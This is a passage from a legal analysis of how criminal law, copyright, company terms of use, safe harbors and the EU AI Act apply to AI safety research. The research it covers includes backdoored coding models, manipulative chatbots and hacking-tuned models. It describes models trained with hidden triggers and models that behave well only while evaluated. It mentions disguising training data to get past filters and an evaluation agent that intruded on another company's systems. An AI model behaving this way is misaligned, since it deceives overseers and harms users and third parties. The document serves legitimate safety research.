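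The current exemptions run until October 2027. The US Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), which lists the renewal requests due by August 24, includes the security-research exemption. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on October 28 that she intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn meaningful opposition. The security-research exemption therefore seems likely to last until October 2030, though the Librarian still has to adopt the rule.

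For cases A and C, section 1201 probably matters little. Both teams start from weights that the developer has released or that they own, so they don't have to bypass any access controls. Training away a model's refusals changes its behavior but doesn't unlock a copyrighted work. The section would become relevant if the team in case C trained its model specifically to defeat copy protection and then gave it to others.

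### Laws against making hacking tools

The offense closest to training an offensive model is making or supplying a hacking tool. Its main international source is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). The article requires countries to criminalize producing, selling, procuring for use, importing or distributing a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend that the device be used to commit one of those offenses. Possession with the same intent is also covered, although countries can opt out of much of the article.

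Fine-tuning a model adapts a program in a fairly literal sense. "Primarily" is harder to apply, because a language model that has learned to hack can usually still do many unrelated tasks. The convention's explanatory report describes the word as a compromise that will usually exclude dual-use devices. A general model with some training in hacking is probably not covered, but one that a team has optimized heavily for break-ins may be.

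Article 6 also imposes no liability where the purpose is not to commit one of the listed offenses, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system." Measuring how dangerous a model could become is not quite either of these, but they are only examples. The general condition is the absence of a criminal purpose, which an honest evaluation team meets.

The United States joined the convention with a reservation on tools for damaging data and systems, and it has no general offense of making hacking software. Prosecutors instead use charges of conspiracy and of aiding someone else's crime. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and offered it on a hacking forum. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received 33 months in prison. He admitted that he knew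 and intended that some customers would use his program to break into victims' computers, though he had not broken into them himself. A safety team that gives its model only to other researchers, for research, is doing something very different.

#### Germany's section 202c

Germany implemented Article 6 in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code. It criminalizes preparing data espionage or interception by producing, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offense. Other sections extend it to preparing to tamper with data or sabotage computers. The maximum sentence was one year in prison and is now two.

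The wording alarmed security professionals, because defenders and attackers can use the same program to find weaknesses. The head of a security company, a computer science professor and a Linux user all complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints, but its interpretation of the law gave them most of what they wanted. It held that a program does not fall under section 202c merely because it is suitable for crime. Someone must have developed or modified it intending it to be used for crime, and this intention must be objectively apparent, for example from the program's design or how the maker advertises it. Ordinary dual-use tools therefore fall outside the offense.

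The court also considered real malware, which the security company collected to test its clients' defenses. Such programs can fall under the section, but the company was not preparing a crime, because its clients had agreed to the tests. According to the court, a risk of prosecution begins when such programs reach people who cannot be assumed to be trustworthy. For model organisms, this suggests that a laboratory may build a malicious model and share it with known colleagues, but that it risks prosecution if it offers the model for public download.

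#### Section 3A in the UK

Britain added section 3A to its Computer Misuse Act 1990 through a 2006 statute. The section applies to any "article," which includes a program or data held in electronic form, so it clearly covers model weights. Each offense carries up to two years in prison:

| Act | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article | Intending its use to commit, or help commit, a computer-misuse offense |
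| Supplying or offering to supply an article | Believing that it is likely to be used in such an offense |
| Obtaining an article | Intending to use it in such an offense, or aiming to have it supplied for one |

A researcher who builds an offensive model for study does not intend its criminal use, so making it is not an offense. Supplying it is riskier, because believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offense is enough, and the section has no research exception. Read literally, "likely to be used" could cover much ordinary security software once enough people have downloaded it. Under guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, prosecutors should consider whether someone developed the article deliberately and solely for computer misuse, and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. The guidance is sensible, but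 like the American policy it governs only prosecutors' discretion.

### Defenses for people who find flaws

A few countries have begun to protect security researchers by statute. A German case shows why researchers want this protection. A freelance programmer investigating a problem for a client found a readable password in software from a company called Modern Solution. The password opened a database holding many other customers' data. The flaw became public, and police searched his home. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 for data espionage, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The company's poor security did not help him, because he had used the password for a purpose it was not meant for.

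In November 2024 the German justice ministry published a draft law under which a researcher's access would no longer count as unauthorized if the researcher intended to find a security gap and report it, and if the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed that week and the draft lapsed. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the German computer science society, still recommended changes to the law.

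Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, and Portugal since December 2025. The British government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026 that it would update the Computer Misuse Act, partly to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals," according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the conditions ministers had in mind were strict.

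| Country | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Statute | No intent to defraud or harm; nothing beyond what is necessary and proportionate; a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72; no publication without the national cybersecurity center's consent |
| Portugal | Statute | Only flaws that the researcher did not create; an immediate report; no profit beyond normal pay; no phishing, malware or disruption; deletion of data within 10 days of the fix |
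| Germany | Lapsed 2024 draft | Intent to find a flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office; access necessary to find it |
| UK | Plan as reported in May 2026 | Scanning internet-facing systems only; British nationals with a particular accreditation; testing in person; stopping as soon as a flaw appears |

The British plan would have protected very few people. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry had the required accreditation, according to The Record. Researchers who had to stop when they found a flaw couldn't confirm that it was real, and owners routinely want that proof before they act. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, objected that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act." But officials had a serious concern that a broad defense would give criminals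 legal cover.

A more basic limit for AI safety work is that these laws and proposals all deal with a researcher who enters or scans somebody else's system, finds an existing flaw and reports it. A team that trains a backdoor into a model has created the flaw itself, which Portugal's conditions expressly exclude, and has no outside owner to notify. The laws and proposals also don't give a team in Britain permission to supply a dangerous model. Most model organisms involve no offense, which protects researchers much better than these defenses do.

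### Case A: the coding model with a trigger

The university laboratory in case A commits no access offense by training its model, because it downloads weights that the developer offers to everyone and runs them on its own machines. If it rents machines from a cloud company, the rental agreement authorizes it to use them. The company's terms might forbid creating malware, and the company could close the account or sue for breach of contract. But under *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy, breaching those terms alone is very unlikely to lead to a federal prosecution.

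Running the flawed code inside the laboratory is not unauthorized access, because the laboratory owns the computer that the vulnerability weakens. Attacking that computer isn't unauthorized access either if the laboratory permits it.

Tool offenses are harder to rule out because the team deliberately built a model that writes exploitable code. In Britain the weights are an "article," but the team intends no crime. In Germany a defense lawyer could argue that weights are data and not a "computer program," but relying on this would be unwise because the software around them plainly is one. The better argument is that the team is preparing a study of detection tools and not an offense, which a written protocol would help to prove.

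Publishing the weights is the step that needs legal advice. The model is not very useful for breaking into computers, because an attacker would have to persuade a victim to write software with it and then find the resulting vulnerability. If the download page describes the backdoor and names the trigger, few people will use the model by mistake, and the laboratory can credibly say it did not think criminal use was likely. Someone could still copy the weights, remove the warning and upload them as a helpful coding assistant. The German court's remark about trustworthiness is a reason to give access on request, at least for a model whose backdoor would survive further training. This makes the research somewhat less open, but the people who most need the model are other researchers who want to test backdoor detectors.

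Testing the backdoor on people who don't know about it would be much riskier. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a similar test without AI, sending patches with subtle flaws to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether reviewers would notice. They said they had taken care to stop the flawed code from being merged. After the test became widely known in 2021, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. If a laboratory secretly used its backdoored model in a real software project and the flawed code reached users, a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory had intentionally damaged the users' computers, and the users could sue.

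### Case C: the model tuned for hacking

In case C, the access offenses also don't prohibit training for maximum hacking skill in itself, as long as every target belongs to the team or to someone who has agreed. Wallace and colleagues trained on practice challenges from security competitions, whose organizers write them for people to break into. A team that copies this method should check that its practice targets are isolated, because the model will try any address it can reach, and a practice machine with an internet connection gives it a route to other people's computers.

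The team is more exposed to tool offenses than the laboratory in case A, because its model would actually help someone break into computers. The team removed the refusals and rewarded successful attacks, so a prosecutor could plausibly say that it had "adapted" the model for that use. The team can respond that its purpose is to measure the danger before a release, or to inform others about a model that is already public, and that it keeps the modified model secure. That should be enough under Article 6, section 202c and section 3A. An outside group can give the same response as the developer, even if the model's license forbids the project, because breaking a license does not establish criminal intent.

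Sharing the weights with a government institute or a named evaluator for defensive tests is also fairly safe, apart from any export license. Releasing them to everyone is not, because the team will have argued in its paper that the model gives attackers real help. Under the British supply offense, that paper would be good evidence that the team believed people were likely to misuse the model. Private sharing is therefore safer than publication under the tool offenses, but the reverse can be true under the export rules. A team with a model trained for both biology and hacking has to satisfy both sets of rules, and the simplest way is to keep the weights where they are and publish only the scores.

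Practice challenges may no longer be hard enough to show what a strong model can do, so researchers may be tempted to test it on real systems. Trying the model on a company's live website without permission would be an ordinary computer crime in all the countries discussed here, and the protections for researchers are poorly suited to such testing. Belgium and Portugal would require the team to only look for flaws and report them quickly, which would be difficult with an autonomous agent working through hundreds of targets. According to The Record, the British plan required accredited people to test in person and did not address AI agents.

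The practical solution is to get the system owner's permission. Many companies invite outsiders to attack specified systems under published rules, and others will sign an agreement for a particular test. The permission should cover automated agents and the methods they may use. Because one owner cannot consent for another, the team also needs permission from any other company whose servers the agents might reach. If an agent accidentally goes beyond the agreed targets, as when one of OpenAI's evaluation agents intruded on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the team can argue that it never intended the access. That argument is weaker if the team saw this happening and let the agent continue.

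## AI companies' terms of use and the campaign for a safe harbor, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract, and a researcher's experiment can breach that contract without breaking any criminal law. People can study a search engine or public social media posts without the owner's help, but the leading commercial chatbots of 2023 required an account, and only the user and the company could see the answers. A company could therefore see who was testing its model and stop them.

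In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned that AI research could be blocked or abandoned, as some research on social media had been. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them.

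### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards." They don't define the first term, but on a plain reading it covers anyone who checks a model for dangerous behavior without an invitation, whatever their motive. The policies also forbid using the service to manipulate or deceive people, so the team in case B would probably need OpenAI's permission to run its manipulative chatbot on an OpenAI model, even if an ethics board had approved the study and every volunteer had consented.

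OpenAI can grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case. An exception may require written terms, and it applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires prior authorization to jailbreak a model into producing harmful output or to train another model on its answers. Google's December 2024 policy forbids getting around safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for education and science, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Companies revise these documents often, so a team should save the version in force when it starts work.

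Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, which is how Betley and colleagues made their insecure-code version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have no separate section on fine-tuning, so the general rules on harmful use apply to the training examples and to the resulting model's output.

People can run an open-weight model without an account, but its license can still restrict what they do with it. OpenAI forbids unsolicited testing of its hosted models, but it released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone retrain or otherwise modify the model for any purpose, and redistribute it if they keep the notices and mark the files they changed. Meta's license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is stricter. It includes a use policy that forbids creating malicious code and removing safety measures.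 If a user breaks the policy, Meta can end the license, and the user must then delete the weights. Google attached its own list of prohibited uses to Gemma 3 in March 2025.

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business contract, the company may suspend a customer who violates its policies, without advance notice where reasonably necessary. It can end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of a written warning. OpenAI lets users appeal.

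A claim for money is less likely, but the contract allows one. It generally caps what either side can owe the other at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a laboratory that had spent $2,000 would normally owe at most $2,000. The cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that knowingly breaking its rules for an experiment qualifies. The cap also doesn't apply to the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, which means paying its losses and legal fees if an outsider brings a claim related to a use that violated the contract. The indemnity clause is probably the most dangerous one for a researcher whose unauthorized experiment harms a stranger.

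Breach of contract is not in itself a crime, and since *Van Buren* it is very unlikely to lead to a federal hacking charge. In an ordinary contract claim, a company has to prove that the breach caused it a loss, and a few thousand unusual prompts from a paying customer usually cost it very little.

Companies can still accuse someone of hacking in civil court. In early 2024, OpenAI responded to a copyright suit from the New York Times by arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Times had lawyers to answer this, but a graduate student facing the same accusation might drop the project.

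### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the team found an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

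To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Southen got no warning or refund, and Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

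Most of the other suspensions are anonymous in the paper to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had good reasons. The paper's account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among colleagues, who described choosing milder experiments, or sharing results only with close contacts, because they didn't know what a company would tolerate. These colleagues had chosen to do this work, so the account leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely and may understate the problem.

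Terms of use may also deter researchers more than abusers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated at least 20,000 images of a kind the European Commission had declared illegal, even though xAI had said it would suspend users who did so. Someone who wants such images can ignore the terms and open another account, which a university usually can't do.

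The team asked companies to make two voluntary promises. Under one of them, the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a researcher who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of use. The researcher would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days, and avoid harming users or their privacy. The company could not be the only judge of whether the researcher had acted in good faith.

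To protect researchers' accounts, the technical safe harbor would have companies make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer an appeal, and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could also approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys.

Companies are likely to worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would be decided afterwards, based on what the person did, so someone who broke the rules would not be protected. Judging conduct afterwards works well for the promise not to sue, but less well for protecting accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block dangerous-looking prompts as they arrive. Having universities approve researchers would help, though Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might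 accept only a few friendly partners.

More than 350 researchers, lawyers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained unclear. But it currently bans unsolicited testing. Its *Terms & policies* page also lists separate policies on research access and on good-faith reports of vulnerabilities, so researchers have to read several documents to work out what is allowed.

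### The petition to the Copyright Office

A company's promise binds only that company, so campaigners also tried to change the law. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss, a technologist, petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. Weiss wanted to let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI systems to study bias. Supporters asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful output.

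In 2024, the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in support of an exemption for good-faith research into harmful AI output, similar to the one for security research. The support was helpful because the section would prosecute violations, but it did not extend the 2022 charging policy to such research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, still says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

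The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important but found too little evidence that section 1201 was hindering it. Researchers had complained mainly about suspended accounts and companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from copyright law would not have changed either.

The Copyright Office's refusal still partly helped researchers, because its view that jailbreak prompts don't break a digital lock gives them a good argument against a company that threatens to sue under section 1201. Courts don't have to agree with the Office, and someone who defeats real encryption or steals a password has a much weaker defense. For ordinary prompting, though, the main obstacle is the company's terms of use, which the Office has no power to change.

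### HackerOne's framework and NIST's draft

HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20. Its customers can adopt it by changing a setting. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, exempts them from conflicting terms of use, and, if someone else sues them, will confirm on request that they acted in good faith.

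The definition of good-faith research is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a security flaw, and it omits the word "solely," so a researcher may have a second aim, such as publishing a paper. But the results must still be used primarily to make the tested system or its users safer. A researcher who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm and tells the company easily meets this condition, but one who trains a model to encourage self-harm in order to test a general detection method meets it less clearly, because the company didn't cause the fault and may have nothing to repair.

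According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. These safeguards are among the most valuable to a researcher, but neither appears in the short statement that companies adopt. The AI safe harbor is also optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs.

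The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and revised them in January 2025. The guidelines similarly recommend that developers offer safe harbors to outside safety researchers, but they are voluntary, so researchers can't enforce them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has terms for outside evaluators.

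### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the two best-known American AI laboratories began giving selected outsiders inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR publishes its own results, an improvement on its earlier terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), Anthropic could have vetoed their entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing.

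Deeper access brought more secrecy about the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. They can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce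 can appeal disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

Apollo's six-person team has four months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the team can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But the team can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the program fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

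These agreements allow tests that the public terms forbid, on material that ordinary customers cannot see. They are far less useful for protecting the field as a whole, because each covers a few named people for an agreed task. A university team that wants to train a backdoor into a model still has to ask the company for permission or work without its involvement.

### What a company's permission cannot cover

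All these arrangements depend on a company giving up its own rights. That settles the question of unauthorized access to the company's own computers.

Other offenses apply whether or not the company consents. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that some countries make it illegal to generate certain images, even for red-teaming, and that the safe harbor they proposed would protect researchers "from civil liability, not criminal liability." They wanted governments to address criminal liability by statute, or at least through a charging policy.

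A company also can't waive someone else's claim. If a test on volunteers harms one of them, or a model's output defames a real person, that person can sue regardless of what the developer has promised. HackerOne's statement says that "third parties are not bound."

Researchers who red-team a model can even lose a protection that ordinary customers have. OpenAI's service terms cover business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, unless the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features. A researcher who did this without permission might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees as well as their own.

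### Case A on a company's service and on open weights

If the laboratory in case A used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train its backdoor into a commercial coding model, this could count as unsolicited safety testing. If the company's filters rejected the training examples and the team disguised them to get them through, the team would also clearly be circumventing safeguards.

The trained model exists only on the company's servers, so a team whose account is suspended could lose the model too, perhaps in the middle of the study. Even without a suspension, the team can't publish the weights or use detection tools that need to read them. Before uploading anything, it should therefore ask the company for a written exception, describing the trigger, the training data, who will use the model and when the company should delete it. A team has good reason to go to this trouble if it needs to know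 whether backdoors survive in that company's products specifically.

Otherwise, open weights are much better, especially under a permissive license. Under Apache 2.0, for example, the laboratory can add the backdoor, run any detector it likes and share the result, and no company can switch the model off. Llama 4's terms ban creating malicious code, and an insecure-code experiment might well break that ban. If Meta ended the license and the laboratory kept distributing the model, Meta could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, although lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights.

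The team may still want to use a commercial model to write its training examples. Since November, OpenAI has barred customers from using its models to prepare training data for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. A deliberately flawed coding model, built to test detectors, is hardly a substitute for a product, and OpenAI expressly permits research that follows its rules. The team should still state in its study plan that nobody will offer the model as a coding assistant, and should generate the examples with an open model if OpenAI's safeguards block the request.

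Neither route changes the team's legal exposure to outsiders. If a stranger builds software with the published weights and loses customer data through the planted flaw, the customers could sue the laboratory for negligence. They never agreed to the license or its disclaimer of warranties, and the developer's permission to modify the model would not be a defense.

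## The EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026: a research exclusion beside a ban on manipulation

A company's permission does not exempt an experiment from the law. The European Union's AI Act, a broad statute on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It works mostly like a product-safety law. It applies to anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based, and to organizations in the EU that use one. Regulators enforce it mainly with fines.

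The Act also bans a short list of practices. Two of these bans come close to describing the chatbot in case B, which a team trains to manipulate people or encourage self-harm, so the team needs to know how far the Act's research exclusions extend.

### What the ban covers

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. A regulator has to establish every element of a ban and a plausible causal link between them.

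| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behavior | The aim or effect is to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior |
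| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret a deceptive technique as one that presents false or misleading information in a way that undermines people's free choice. One example is a system that recognizes when someone is evaluating it, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes behaving badly. Safety researchers build some model organisms to behave this way.

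The system must be capable of causing substantial distortion, but it need not have done so yet. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that encourages self-harm reaches the threshold, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't.

Both bans can apply to a system because of its effect alone, even if no one intended harm, so researchers can't rely on the argument about intent that protects them under many criminal statutes. Their study plan and locked server still help as evidence that the system was unlikely to harm anyone.

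The ban applies to three acts:

- **Placing on the market** means first making a system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Online access and downloads both count.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system to someone for its first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.
- **Use** means any later use of a system that someone has already released or put into service, including misuse.

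Training is not on this list.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies, so a public university's exposure depends on the country.

### The two research exclusions

The AI Act has two exclusions for research, which limit what the Act covers and are not defenses to a violation. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

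The European Commission's guidelines give an example of each research exclusion. Under Article 2(8), developers may experiment with manipulative techniques that the ban could cover in a consumer product. Under Article 2(6), researchers may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI system, "notwithstanding the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a)." The second example helps a team planning a manipulation study, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

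The research exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. In one example from the guidelines, a city recruits volunteers and tries to identify them with facial recognition in the streets during carnival. The exclusion doesn't cover this test, even though the volunteers agreed to it. The Act has a special regime for real-world tests, but it is for high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, and it leaves the bans in Article 5 in force. It therefore doesn't exempt a manipulative chatbot from the ban.

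Article 2(6) contains no such exception. A system built solely for scientific research can stay outside the Act even when people use it, so this exclusion is more useful for experiments on volunteers.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing either exclusion or the two manipulation bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or CSAM. Those bans took effect on December 2. The regulation's preamble mentions red-teaming as a legitimate use in connection with CSAM, subject to national law, but contains nothing similar for manipulation. Researchers who study manipulation therefore still depend on the general exclusions.

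The research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) remain vague. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an outline of the Commission's planned guidance, reports that stakeholders asked how the exclusions apply in practice, especially to pre-clinical research and product development. Answers to those questions might not help much with a model deliberately trained to behave harmfully.

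### A company laboratory

The phrase "sole purpose" causes the most trouble for companies. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) as covering only systems or models that a developer both builds and uses exclusively for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but its preamble distinguishes it from product-oriented research, which has to rely on Article 2(8) and loses that protection once the system goes into service.

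Suppose a company trains a model to deceive its users, works out how to detect the deception, and publishes a paper. A year later, its engineers add the detector to a commercial chatbot. The company has a good argument that the deceptive model had only a scientific purpose, because the detector is a separate product and nobody sold or deployed the model. If the company trained the model specifically to tune the filter on its next release, the work looks more like product development. Article 2(8) would then exclude the work from the Act, but only during the research phase.

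That phase could end without any public release. If the filter team starts using the deceptive model every day to generate test conversations, a regulator could say the company has put it into service for its own use. But if the model interacts only with other models, it doesn't distort any person's behavior, so the ban still does not apply.

The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, could still matter. Pistillo argues that when a company builds such a model into its own system and puts that system into service, even internally, the model counts as placed on the market under the preamble. The company would then have duties such as keeping technical documentation. However, the same part of the preamble exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't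 affect people's rights. A contained detection experiment probably meets these conditions.

### Products already on the market

Researchers who test an existing product have weaker protection than those who build their own model. Article 2(8) no longer covers the product because it is already on the market. Its developer also didn't build it solely for research, and according to the Act's preamble, such a system remains subject to the Act even when people use it for research.

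A team that instructs a commercial chatbot to manipulate volunteers may therefore have a worse claim to the exclusion than one that trains a manipulative model specifically for the evaluation, although prompting creates nothing that anyone could later steal or misuse. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models," so a system built specifically for research might qualify even if it uses an ordinary general-purpose model. A team relying on this argument should build its own research application around the model and keep it separate from any product, though a court could still reject the argument.

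Testing the product on simulated users carries much less legal risk, because the ban requires an effect on a person. The European Commission expects users not to bypass a provider's safeguards to do something Article 5 bans, but simulated conversations are not a banned practice.

### Weights posted for other researchers

Publishing weights raises three difficult questions. The first is whether a free download is part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes models to attract customers or staff will struggle to deny that it is. A university that posts a model beside a paper has a better case for denying it, but being nonprofit isn't enough, because an organization can supply things commercially without making a profit.

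In addition, Article 5's ban applies to AI systems, and weights are a model. Under the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Bare weights may therefore fall outside the ban, but a download that includes a working chat program probably doesn't. Relying entirely on this distinction would be risky, because adding an interface takes a few minutes.

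It's also unclear whether the Article 2(6) exemption still applies after a model is released publicly. The original team may have had only a scientific purpose, but it can't guarantee that everyone who downloads the model will too. Pistillo cites an argument by Hacker and colleagues that a public release probably ends the exemption for this reason. The Act's separate exclusion for open-source systems doesn't cover practices banned under Article 5.

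Even if all three arguments failed, a regulator would still have to show that the system was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission considers whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and took suitable measures to prevent it. A clear label and access limited to identified researchers would help the provider a great deal, though a label alone is a weak precaution for a model that encourages self-harm.

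### When retraining makes someone a provider

Most people who train a model to behave harmfully start with somebody else's model. If retraining it made them the provider of a new general-purpose model, they would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with "systemic risk," the Act's category for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

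Under separate guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Their duties as a provider cover only the modification.

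Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. A team that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 6,000 conversations of 500 tokens each uses about 6 × 70 billion × 3 million operations, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸. Even the lowest fallback threshold, 3.3 × 10²², is about 26,000 times higher. Malicious fine-tuning with a budget in the millions of dollars could come much closer, particularly on a small model. But the provider rules apply only to models on the market, and a team that keeps its weights private has not placed its model on the market.

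Someone who builds a system, such as a chatbot, around another developer's model and releases it under their own name is the provider of that system, even if they used less computing power than the threshold. They can therefore break Article 5 without being the provider of the underlying model.

### What the code of practice promises outside evaluators

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess. Signatories therefore have to test for much the same behavior that Article 5 bans.

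They also promise access to outsiders. After a release, a company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may choose the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. Models at least as safe as one the company has already assessed are exempt.

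The code goes further than most companies' terms of use, because signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In practice this should rule out both lawsuits and account bans. The evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- intentionally misuse confidential user data;
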